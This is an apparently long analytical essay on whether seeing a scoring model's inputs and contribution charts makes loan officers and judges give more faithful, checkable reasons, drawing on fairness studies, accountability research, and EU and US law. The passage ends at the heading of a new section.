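# Does Seeing a Model's Inputs Make Human Reviewers Reason More Transparently? Evidence from Criminal Justice and Lending

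## What reviewers can be shown, and what counts as transparent reasoning

Courts, lenders and many other institutions use statistical models to advise the people who make decisions about others. A model takes information about a person, such as age, income or prior arrests, and returns a score or a recommendation. These pieces of information are the model's *inputs* (machine-learning papers call them features). A human *reviewer*, such as a judge or a loan officer, then either follows the recommendation or *overrides* it by deciding differently. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys over 100 papers on this arrangement. According to the survey, the arrangement is appealing because full automation raises safety, ethical and legal concerns, and people working alone can be slow and inaccurate.

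Institutions also want reviewers to give reasons, because a judge, unlike a score, can answer questions. There is dispute over whether seeing a model's inputs and their weights makes those reasons more open and more truthful. What reviewers notice about a model, what they decide, and what reasons they give are separate outcomes, and one can change without the others.

Two invented people will serve as examples. The first is a woman who works full time and asks an online lender for $12,000 to pay off her credit cards. A model estimates her chance of repaying on time at 44% and recommends refusal. The second is a man of 23, arrested for theft, with two earlier arrests and one missed court date. A *risk assessment*, a tool that scores a defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested again, rates him 7 out of 10. A loan officer must decide her case and a judge must decide his, and either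 may have to explain the decision.

### Five things a reviewer can see

Disclosure to the loan officer or the judge can stop at any of these points:

| What the reviewer sees | Loan applicant | Bail defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 44% chance of repaying on time | 7 out of 10 |
| The list of inputs | Loan amount, purpose, employment, college | Age, prior arrests, missed court dates, charge |
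| The person's values | $12,000, credit-card debt, full-time, a women's college | 23, two, one, theft |
| Each input's contribution | Full-time work raises her score by so much, the college lowers it by so much | His age adds two points, the missed date adds one |
| Facts about groups | The model approves 40% of women and 60% of men, and the college input tracks gender | The tool scores one racial group higher on average, and arrests track where police patrol |

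If the loan officer sees only the score, she can agree or disagree with "44%", and any reason she writes has to come from the rest of the file. If she sees the list of inputs, she can object to what the model leaves out, such as a raise the applicant got last month. Reviewers who see the values of those inputs can catch errors. For example, the judge may spot an arrest that belongs to another man of the same name.

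Reviewers who see how much each input contributed to a decision can judge whether its weight is proportionate. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people to think aloud about automated decisions, including a loan refusal that listed the contribution of existing debts as minus 7. One participant thought the information relevant but the figure "out of proportion", an objection that a list of inputs alone would not have allowed.

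Facts about groups are different because no single file contains them. Someone has to count decisions over many people and give the reviewer the result. A reviewer can also learn the size of a gap between groups without learning how it arises, or the reverse.

(Lai and colleagues use a wider term, "AI assistance elements", which also takes in a model's accuracy and its confidence. Those help a reviewer decide how far to trust a model in general. They don't explain why one applicant got 44%.)

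Experiments on "showing people the features" mostly test the effect of showing how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had 350 US participants read loan profiles adapted from the lending site Prosper, predict whether each borrower would repay on time and, for some profiles, write a short reason. Only some participants saw a chart of contributions, but all of them saw the model's prediction, details such as the borrower's occupation, loan amount and employment status, and how common or how high each value was among past borrowers. In a similar study by Binns and colleagues, the control group got no explanation but still read a description of the person, including details such as the share of a car-insurance customer's driving done at night.

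Such studies compare people who see the input values with people who see the values plus an explanation. This comparison can help a lender choose a screen layout, but it does not show what would happen if a court that had given its judges only a number began to give them the inputs behind it. A null result on charts would not show that visible inputs make no difference.

In the study by Goyal and colleagues, participants learned after ten profiles that the model had approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some of those whose profiles listed a university also saw how strongly each university was associated with gender. Others got only a general warning that a model can discriminate through unexpected inputs, with zip code and race as the example.

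### How a contribution chart works

In this literature, an *explanation* is any display that shows the reviewer why the model gave its output. Binns and colleagues compared four kinds. The first lists how strongly each input counted for or against the person, the second gives the change in an input that would have reversed the result, the third describes a similar past case, and the fourth gives statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation. The most common explanation is a chart of *input contributions*, which is of the first kind. For a simple model, anyone can work out these contributions by hand.

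Goyal and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds a starting value and one number per input, called its contribution, then converts the total into a probability. For a numerical input, the contribution is a weight multiplied by the person's rescaled value, while for a category such as "full-time" it is the category's weight. The chart draws each contribution as a bar to the right (towards repaying) or to the left (towards paying late).

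Suppose the lender's model uses gender, and suppose the applicant's $12,000 is 1.2 standard deviations above the average loan. With a weight of −0.25 on loan amount, that input contributes 1.2 × −0.25 = −0.30. The other weights are invented too:

| Input | Her value | Model with gender | Model with college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Loan amount | 1.2 above average | −0.30 | −0.30 |
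| Employment | Full-time | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Purpose | Credit-card debt | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Gender | Female | −0.40 | absent |
| College | Women's college | absent | −0.40 |
| Total | | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The model converts the total to a probability using 1 / (1 + e^−total). A total of −0.25 gives 44%, which is below the lender's 50% cut-off, so the model recommends refusal. If men get +0.40 where women get −0.40, a man with an otherwise identical file has a total of +0.55 and a probability of 63%, so the model recommends approval. The effect of gender is hard to overlook on the chart, where the bar labelled "gender" is the longest one pointing left.

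Gender is a *protected characteristic*, a trait on which the law forbids or limits discrimination, and bias that works through such a trait itself is *direct bias*. A women's college is a *proxy* for gender, because it is correlated with gender but is not itself a protected characteristic. Bias that works through a proxy is *indirect bias*. As the last column shows, replacing gender with the applicant's college in the model leaves her total, her 44% and the length of the longest bar unchanged, but the word "gender" no longer appears. An officer who knows that the college admits only women can still connect the bar to gender, but one who doesn't will probably read it as a judgment of the school.

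After the swap, the bias is indirect and affects only the women who have the proxy. If co-educational colleges have a weight of +0.05, a woman from one of them, with the same job and the same loan, gets a total of +0.20 and a 55% chance, so the model recommends approval. A reviewer who looks at a handful of charts may therefore see women approved and conclude that the model is not biased against women.

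The version with the college is also the realistic one. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's latest amendment to the main US rule against credit discrimination, allows a scoring system to include age but no other protected characteristic. The Prosper data did not include gender, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to the legal ban on considering it in loan decisions. They therefore assigned genders to real borrowers so that 40% of women and 60% of men repaid on time, then assigned universities to fit the genders.

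This made the women's colleges an unusually clean proxy for gender. Each had a correlation with gender of at least 0.27 in absolute value, while no other numerical input went above 0.014. In a real loan file, the link to gender could be spread over occupation, loan purpose, working hours and many other inputs. Eight bars of −0.05 do as much harm as one of −0.40, but none would stand out. If reviewers struggle with a proxy in a single bar, they should do worse with one spread over many.

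Contribution charts have two further weaknesses, and neither needs a biased model.

- They can be incomplete. The models in the study by Goyal and colleagues used 14 inputs from the loan data, plus gender or university, but participants saw only five of the 14. The researchers had a good reason (they wanted to avoid overwhelming people), yet it means the visible bars did not add up to the score.
- They depend on a baseline. Suppose a programmer recodes the gender model so that women get 0 and men get +0.80, and lowers the starting value from +0.10 to −0.30. Every applicant keeps exactly the same probability. But the woman's gender bar now has a length of zero, and her chart looks innocent.

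### The parity ratio and the 80% rule

Because a chart describes one case, a gap between groups needs a measure of its own. The *parity ratio* is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. With the rates that Goyal and colleagues built into their profiles:

0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

(They rounded this to "about 65%" for their participants.) A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio above 1 means the group expected to lose out did better. The ratio ignores who would have repaid. If the women in a pool repaid less often than the men, even a model that predicted every case correctly would have a ratio below 1. A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove a fault.

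The usual rule of thumb is that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. It comes from 1978 hiring guidelines that remain in the federal regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a rate below that threshold as evidence of "adverse impact". If 60% of men are approved, at least 48% of women must be approved to meet the threshold, and a ratio of 0.67 falls below it.

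The guidelines add that a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Each participant in the study by Goyal and colleagues judged five women and five men at a time. If a participant approved two women and three men, approving one more woman would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 1. A gap of 40% against 60% reaches the conventional level of significance only with about fifty people in each group. One loan officer's ratio over ten files therefore means almost nothing. Averages over many participants are more stable, and the researchers compared groups of 45 or more.

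The rule's legal standing is weakening. It is a rule about employment that Goyal and colleagues applied to loans. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the federal statute on job discrimination. The EEOC's agenda projected that a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines would come in November 2026, though National Law Review noted that none had appeared when it reported on the plan.

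In lending, the CFPB's 2026 amendment, which took effect in July, removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking criterion could be unlawful because of its results. The consumer-law publisher NCLC objects that the old wording had stood largely unchanged since 1977. Neutral criteria are now unlawful under the regulation only if they are designed to work as proxies, or if someone applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage a group. Researchers can still use 80% as a yardstick. The change arguably also makes a truthful record of a reviewer's reasons more valuable, since a complainant now has to prove intention.

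### Three tests of transparent reasoning

A *stated reason* is the justification a reviewer writes or speaks for a decision. It counts as transparent reasoning if it passes three tests:

1. It names the considerations the reviewer used. "He missed a court date in March" does this, and "the totality of the circumstances" does not.
2. It is *faithful*, meaning that what it names actually moved the decision.
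3. An outsider can check it.

Reasons often pass one test and fail another. Suppose the loan officer refuses the applicant and writes "loan amount too high". That names a consideration, and anyone can confirm that $12,000 is well above the average. But if she would have approved the same loan for a graduate of a co-educational college, the amount did not make the difference. Her reason is then a *rationalisation*, meaning that it sounds acceptable but did not affect the decision, though she may well believe it.

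The judge can also give a faithful reason that fails one of the other tests. "Something about him worried me" may be faithful, but it names nothing that anyone could discuss. "His manner in the courtroom worried me" is more specific and may be just as faithful, but if the court keeps no video, no outsider can check it. A judge who writes "the tool gave him a 7 and I always detain at 7" passes all three tests if that is her practice. Her reasoning is poor by most standards, but it is transparent, and a defence lawyer can challenge it.

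An outsider can usually check whether a fact the reviewer cites is true by glancing at the file. Checking whether the fact affected the decision is harder, because the file is not enough. The natural test is to change the fact, keep everything else fixed and see whether the decision changes. An experimenter can do this across many reviewers, and an auditor can approximate it by comparing a reviewer's past cases, but nobody can do it for a single real decision. Even if someone could, the result can mislead. If a missed court date and the current charge would each have been enough for detention, removing either one would not change the decision, though both may have influenced it.

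Researchers who study explanations of AI systems faced the same problem earlier and have useful terms for it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The paper warns that where there are legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers use indirect measures of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Measuring the faithfulness of judges' explanations is probably no easier.

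People also give explanations for purposes other than describing what happened. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), drawing on work in psychology, lists several: learning, teaching, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame, and justification and persuasion. A refusal letter or a detention order largely serves to justify a decision, so its writer has a motive to pick the reason that is easiest to defend.

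Faithfulness to the model is easily confused with faithfulness to the reviewer's own decision. In a logistic regression, the bars are the actual terms of the sum, so a complete chart is faithful to the model. If the officer copies the longest bar into her reason and writes "college attended", she has described the model correctly. She has described her own decision only if that bar influenced her. She may instead have decided when she saw "44%" and then used the chart to find something to write, and her written reason would be the same either way.

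US lending law requires part of this. The CFPB's official commentary on refusals requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which covers naming and faithfulness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying "too short a period of residence". In terms of the table of disclosures, the applicant is shown part of the list of inputs but not how much each input contributed.

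### Accountability and perceived fairness

*Accountability* means having to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A judge whose rulings go to an appeal court is accountable, but she may protect herself with stock phrases that no one can fault, which leaves her reasoning hidden. A loan officer who writes full and honest reasons into a file that nobody opens is transparent without being accountable. Showing reviewers a model's inputs might affect accountability or transparency without affecting the other, so evidence that reviewers feel more accountable is not evidence that their reasons are true.

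Perceived fairness is even further from transparent reasoning. It is how fair a decision seems to people, often those in the position of the applicant or defendant, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Binns and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with statements such as "The decision-making process was fair" on a five-point scale, and expressly set aside the question of how faithfully an explanation conveys the model's logic. In their online studies, with 325 and 65 participants, the style of explanation mattered mainly to people who saw several styles side by side.

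*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies of how fair people think algorithmic decisions are, and separates these perceptions from formal measures like the parity ratio. It also distinguishes between ratings of the outcome, the procedure, the information given, and the respect shown to the person. A fluent but false explanation could be rated highly for the information it gives.

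People can also rate a model as fair when it openly uses a protected characteristic. One participant interviewed by Binns and colleagues saw no problem with refusing a young man cheap car insurance, because young men have more accidents. And when a chart reveals a bar for gender that reviewers could not see before, their ratings of the model's fairness should fall. A study that treated lower ratings as a failure would score the chart worse for giving reviewers this information.

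## The case that visible inputs make reviewers answerable

When a loan officer follows a model's advice and someone later objects, she can reply that the computer recommended it. Supporters of visible inputs would say that this is a fair reply only as long as she cannot see why the computer recommended it. Their argument has three steps:

1. A reviewer can own a decision only if she knows the grounds of the advice she acted on.
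2. If she knows the grounds, she can accept or reject them openly.
3. If she records a rejection, other people can check it.

Philosophers have mostly worked on the claim about ownership, while legal scholars have mostly studied what happens when someone has to write reasons down. Psychologists have tested how people think when they expect to explain themselves, and their results support the view only under certain conditions.

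### Knowing the grounds of the advice

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) start from what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which an automated decision wrongs someone and nobody can fairly be blamed. In their example, a company's hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. If the system rejects her with no human involved, the developers may have had no way to foresee the error, and it is hard to single anyone out because so many people helped to build, approve and buy the system. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make the final decision. They argue that someone who can be blamed has an incentive to take care, and that April should be able to demand an apology from somebody.

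Putting Herbert, the human resources manager, in charge does not close the gap. Most philosophers accept that people are directly responsible for an action only if they can know what they are doing. Someone who flips a switch and, by a freak chain of events, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. But if a reputable body has accredited the system and it gives no explanation, he cannot know that he is also discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for that.

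An explanation changes what Herbert can know. If it shows that race and gender lowered April's rank, the discrimination is easy to see. If the system worked through proxies, such as her university, hobbies and zip code, Herbert may still notice that the university is historically Black and that most residents of her zip code are Black. He can then check how the system rated similar candidates. Baum and colleagues admit that this takes background knowledge. A manager who has never heard that models can discriminate may see nothing odd in these factors, and then the blame may pass to whoever failed to train him.

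Their other argument, arguably the better one, does not depend on bias. Suppose Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three because of her work experience, her grades at Yale and a foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three. Perhaps it has a bug, or perhaps it has detected that people with exactly this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons Herbert can't tell which, so he acts arbitrarily whether he keeps her or drops her. Even if he wanted to harm the company by hiring badly, he would not know which to do. And if the system's recommendation matches his own choice, he did not need it. A recommendation without reasons is either useless to him or leaves him unable to take responsibility for the result.

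A reviewer who disagrees with the model could go by which of them has been right more often. Baum and colleagues reply that the two records may be equally good, and that a company rarely learns who the best applicant was. Their reply is stronger for hiring than for lending or bail. A lender finds out which borrowers repaid, and a court finds out which released defendants came back, so both can compare the model's record with the reviewer's, at least for people who got the loan or the release. A reviewer who knows that the model is much more accurate than she is has a reason to follow it without seeing its inputs.

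Baum and colleagues distinguish disagreements between reviewer and model about facts from disagreements about how much weight the facts should carry. If the tool counts two earlier arrests for the 23-year-old defendant and the judge finds that one belongs to another man, they disagree about a fact. If the tool correctly records that he missed a court date, but the judge learns that he was in hospital that day, they disagree about whether the missed date should count against him. To settle the question of weight, the judge needs to see how much that date added to the score, so the argument supports showing how much each input contributed and not just listing the inputs.

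This argument also counts against counterfactual explanations, a popular alternative. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. He still does not know whether the system treated the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree, as a mark against her character, or both, and he may agree with only one of these reasons.

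In *Accuracy is not all you need*, Buijsman (2026) argues that a model's accuracy is not the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. He is answering philosophers who reject the whole demand for explanations. As he describes their position, doctors have often used treatments that worked for reasons nobody understood, and if a more accurate model leads to fewer mistakes, insisting on one that people can understand may harm patients. Buijsman cites an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly kept their first answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters did worse and put in less effort with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one.

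These results show that an accurate model is not enough, but not that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that current explanations usually fall short of what their supporters want. He would instead avoid using an opaque model where a person only checks its output, and give it a supporting role in which she can explain her decision without mentioning the model. A loan officer might then be fully answerable for a refusal without seeing any explanation of the model's output.

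The phrase "in a position to know" also covers an officer who never looks at the chart. She could have known what it contained, so people can blame her for discrimination that she did not notice. This helps a complainant, but it doesn't make the officer's written reasons any more truthful. Baum and colleagues add in a footnote that an explanation also puts the reviewer in a position to cite the reasons she thought justified the decision when she made it, but she is equally free to cite other reasons.

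### Accepting or rejecting the grounds in writing

Suppose the loan officer wants to approve the woman who asked for $12,000. If she sees only "44%", she can write little more than that she disagrees. If she has the chart from the model that uses college, she can write, "I give no weight to the college. Without that −0.40 the total is +0.15, which is 54%, so I approve." A colleague can check the arithmetic in a minute and, with the officer's other files, whether she ignores the college every time or only for applicants she likes.

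A reviewer who agrees with the model leaves less to check. An officer who refuses the loan and writes "I accept the model's assessment" has accepted the chart's college bar along with the others, whether or not she thought about it. But because the chart was visible, she can no longer say that she had no way of knowing about it.

*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) surveys the legal literature on why decision-makers should give written reasons. Reasons should improve the decision itself, show respect for the person it affects, allow that person to contest it, and strengthen the institution's authority by making it accountable, legitimate and predictable. Three of the mechanisms the paper describes apply directly to a reviewer who can see a model's inputs.

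First, writing down reasons delays the decision, and one that seemed obvious may prove hard to put into words. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom they quote, adds that a duty to give reasons can "drive out illegitimate reasons" when nothing else would explain the result. For example, an officer who can find nothing to write except "women's college" may reconsider the decision.

Schauer also notes that a reason is always broader than the case it decides. If the officer writes that she gives no weight to the college, she has stated something like a rule, and the next applicant from that college can expect the same treatment. Numbers make such a commitment more precise; for example, "I discounted the college input entirely" is easier to apply to the next file than "I took a holistic view".

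Finally, giving reasons creates a record. Martin Shapiro, another scholar in the survey, describes judicial review of government agencies as retracing how the administrators decided, which a court can hardly do without a written record. The person who lost can use the same record to judge whether an appeal is worth the money.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues nevertheless doubt that AI-generated explanations can provide most of the benefits of human reason-giving. Duties to give reasons affect people because people fear reversal, dislike embarrassment and want their colleagues' respect, and none of these motives applies to a model. Its explanations can build trust in the system, but the researchers consider that dangerous when the other benefits are missing. They object mainly to machine explanations that replace human ones. A loan officer who writes her own reasons still feels the usual pressures,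 so the objection applies to her only if she just copies the model's top-ranked factor into the form.

They distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. A company explains a layoff by saying that it no longer needs the workers, and justifies it by adding that a recession has cut demand. A contribution chart explains a score but gives no argument that loan amount or college *should* count, so the reviewer has to supply one herself.

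Most of this argument is about what a duty to give reasons ought to do, so the experiments on accountability are a better guide to its effects in practice.

### When people expect to explain themselves

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) reviews research on accountability from many fields to help US intelligence agencies. The findings are mixed. In some experiments, accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities and took contrary evidence more seriously. In others, they became defensive, put more money into failing projects, and fell for arguments that sounded good but were wrong.

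Timing explains much of the difference. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, found that people think more even-handedly when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to justify how they reached their decision. People who have already committed themselves tend to use the extra thought to defend what they did. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock added that people must also respect the audience and not know its views. He said, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

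It matters that the audience's views are unknown, because a loan officer who knows that her manager dislikes risky loans can easily refuse them and cite the risk. If she doesn't know what the manager thinks, she has to anticipate objections from several sides, and the easiest way to do that is to examine the evidence properly.

This is good news for supporters of visible inputs, and it has a clear implication for design. Before an officer opens the file, the lender should tell her that she will have to explain how she used each input. It should then show her the chart and ask for her reasoning before she clicks "approve" or "refuse". If the form asking for her reasoning appears only after the click, the chart becomes material for defending a decision she has already made. The screen shows the same information in both cases, so a study that varies the display and ignores the timing could miss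 the difference.

The effect of accountability also depends on what reviewers must answer for. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) compares people who must justify their procedure with people judged by their results. In the laboratory, having to justify a procedure usually works better. It makes people less likely to keep investing in something that is failing, and it leads them to search more thoroughly for information. One proposed explanation is that people feel less stress, and so can think better, when they know a sound method will protect them. Visible inputs suit this kind of accountability because they give the reviewer a procedure to describe.

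Patil and colleagues are sceptical, though, about how far these results apply outside the laboratory. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what their evaluators considered a good procedure, whereas employees usually do. A judge knows what her appeal court has accepted before, and a loan officer has a compliance manual. Reviewers who know the approved phrases can satisfy everyone by conforming, which Patil and colleagues warn may lower the quality of the reviewers' judgment. Courts and banks therefore seldom meet the condition that produced the best results in experiments, an audience with unknown views. An institution could come closer to it by sending a random sample of decisions to outside readers whose preferences the reviewers cannot guess.

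Small differences in wording may also matter. According to Patil and colleagues, "help us to understand why you see things as you do" conveys friendly curiosity, while "justify" or "defend" sounds like a prosecution. They suspect that some of the apparent advantage of procedural accountability comes from the respect shown by interviewing people about their method.

Tetlock and Mellers mention a finding that complicates the case for showing reviewers more inputs. In some experiments, accountability made people more easily distracted by information of little predictive value. Someone who expects questions may want to show that she considered everything. A chart with fourteen bars, most of them tiny, would give an accountable officer many inputs to consider that barely affect the score. The likely remedy is a shorter chart, but that brings back the problem of bars that do not add up to the score.

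Tetlock and Mellers also distinguish how accountability can change what people say they think from how it can change the way they think. This is close to the difference between a stated reason and a faithful one. A loan officer may start writing fuller, more careful reasons because she has become more self-critical, or because she has learned what her readers like.

### Seeing bias in an algorithm and in oneself

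Other research suggests that a model's advice could help reviewers notice prejudice, including their own. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) asked participants to make ratings and then judge how far bias had affected those ratings. Participants saw more bias in the ratings of an algorithm trained on their decisions than in the decisions themselves. In one version, participants saw more bias in their own ratings when they were told that an algorithm had produced them than when they knew the ratings were theirs.

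Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* reports that participants were more likely to see racial bias in an algorithm's decisions than in their own. The result is more convincing because they were equally likely to see the influence of defensible considerations in both, so they were not simply harsher on the algorithm. It is also more convincing because the gap held among participants who belonged to the disadvantaged group, and when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching the bias judgments of another person who saw the same decisions. The bonus makes it harder to attribute the gap to politeness about oneself.

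Participants were also more likely to correct for bias in decisions attributed to an algorithm than in their own. On a hopeful reading, the loan officer would find it easier to call a preference unfair when it appears as a bar labelled "gender" on a model's chart than when it is her own. If the lender trained the model on its officers' past decisions, the chart may show her a bias in her office's decisions that she would deny if a colleague pointed it out.

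However, participants were just as able to see bias in other people's decisions as in the decisions of algorithms trained on their own choices. The effect seems to come from looking at a decision that is not one's own, and an algorithm is one convenient source of such decisions. This is a problem for the argument about ownership, because a reviewer sees bias most easily while the recommendation belongs to the model, and accountability is supposed to make the decision hers. If she adopts the recommendation and has to defend it, she may again fail to see her own bias. These experiments did not test that guess, but it is another reason to ask for her assessment of the inputs before she commits herself.

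The experiments changed whose decisions people thought they were judging, but did not test contribution charts. The comparison therefore supports the idea that people will criticise a model's use of race or gender if they recognise it, but not that a chart will help them recognise a proxy for either.

### What European law lets the reviewer see

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, attempts to write this view into law. It classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", including assessing people's creditworthiness and helping judges apply the law to facts. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use.

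*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) divides what Article 14 requires of an overseer into understanding and acting. She must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on machines. She must also be able to disregard the output, reverse it or stop the system. The developer must build in the technical means for this. The bank or court that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

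An overseer must therefore receive enough information to interpret a score. But the article doesn't require a contribution chart or even a list of inputs, and the measures it does require depend on the risks and the context. A developer could argue that clear instructions and a warning about error rates are enough for a simple tool. Someone reasoning like Baum and colleagues would disagree, because an officer who knows that a model is 80% accurate still can't say why it rejected a particular applicant.

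Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so that people can trace how the system functioned. But Article 14 does not require the overseer to write down why she followed or overrode a recommendation. Without such a note, an outsider can see that she departed from the score but cannot examine her reasons.

Corrêa and colleagues raise two more problems. First, the Act relies on explanations to help oversight without accounting for evidence that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Second, because the Act does not require proper organisational oversight, too much of the burden may fall on the individual overseer, whom they call the "weakest link". A bank could use visible inputs to shift the burden in this way, by showing a busy officer a chart, giving her ninety seconds to review it, and holding her responsible for whatever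 she missed.

None of this binds lenders yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for these high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### What European law tells the applicant

Under Article 86 of the same Act, the person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation when a bank or public body bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system and it significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank or public body, not the system's developer, must explain the role that the AI system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank can't easily describe the main elements of its officer's decision unless the officer has told someone what they were, so the article gives banks an indirect reason to keep notes. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so lawyers can argue about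 whether it already applies.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, contains older rights. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her ask, at least in such cases, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

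The argument then depends on what counts as real human involvement in a decision. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, quoted by Corrêa and colleagues, require someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision" and contrast this with a "token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice considered a related question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan after receiving the applicant's score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had not made any decision itself. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank that refused her did not know how the agency had calculated the score. Corrêa and colleagues take the ruling to mean that human involvement must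 be significant and able to influence the outcome.

The ruling discourages adding a reviewer for appearances. If a bank's officers follow a purchased score nearly every time, the agency that sells the score must comply with Article 22. A bank that wants to show that its officers exercise judgment needs evidence, and a file of their overrides with reasons would be good evidence.

In February 2025 the Court clarified what the applicant can learn. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of which personal data the company had used, how it had used them, and what procedure it had actually applied. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must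 give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Herbert got the same form of explanation and could not tell how much the bribe had counted. It may be ideal for a customer who wants to know what to change before she applies again, but it is less useful to a reviewer who has to decide whether the model weighted each fact properly. An explanation that satisfies the Court may therefore be the wrong one to show a loan officer.

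Under the two GDPR articles, careful human review can also weaken an applicant's claim to hear about the model's logic. If a bank's officer reviews each file with real care, the decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fixes this, because it also covers decisions that a human makes based on a model's output.

### What US lending law requires

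In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she did not reach the lender's minimum score is not specific enough, and the lender cannot leave out a principal reason because it would puzzle her.

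The applicant receives these reasons, but the law does not require the loan officer to see them first. A lender can have software pick the inputs that lowered the score most, turn them into standard phrases and send the letter, while the officer sees only "44%". The letter may then describe the model accurately without showing anything about how the officer reasoned.

The official commentary to Regulation B can require a lender that combines a model with human judgment to disclose the reviewer's reasons for a refusal. If the model's score alone leads to refusal, the stated reasons must come from the inputs it scored. If the applicant passes the model and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band that requires an officer's review, and the officer refuses, the letter must draw on both. Suppose the lender sends every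 score between 40% and 60% to an officer. An applicant refused with a score of 44% would then be entitled to reasons drawn from the officer's review as well as from the model's inputs.

This duty requires a human reviewer's reasons to be stated, but only for refusals, which limits its use in detecting bias. An officer who overrides the model in an applicant's favour sends no one a list of reasons. If she does this more often for men with a 44% score than for women with the same score, each approval looks generous on its own, and the refused women get letters while the men's approvals go unexplained.

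The 2026 amendment to Regulation B, which removed the effects test, left these notice duties in place. CFPB guidance from 2022 and 2023 applied them to complex algorithms. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so lenders would still have it if the agency abandoned that guidance.

| Rule | Who receives information | What they receive | Must the reviewer record her own reasons? |
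|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 for credit scoring) | The reviewer | Enough to understand and interpret the output, and the power to override it | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly, though the user must be able to explain the decision |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The affected person, on request | The logic of a solely automated decision, and a chance to contest it | No |
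| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | Only in effect, when her judgment contributed to a refusal |

Article 14 is the only one of these rules about what the reviewer sees, and it does not require her to write anything. The others deal with reasons given to the applicant, who may never learn what was on the reviewer's screen. The full argument requires a reviewer who both sees the grounds for the advice and has to record her response to them. Criminal courts come closer to this than lenders do, since some US jurisdictions require judges to explain in writing why they depart from a risk assessment's recommendation. Even there, the judge may not see how the tool weighed its inputs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a score whose weights were a trade secret.

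## The case that visible inputs supply excuses

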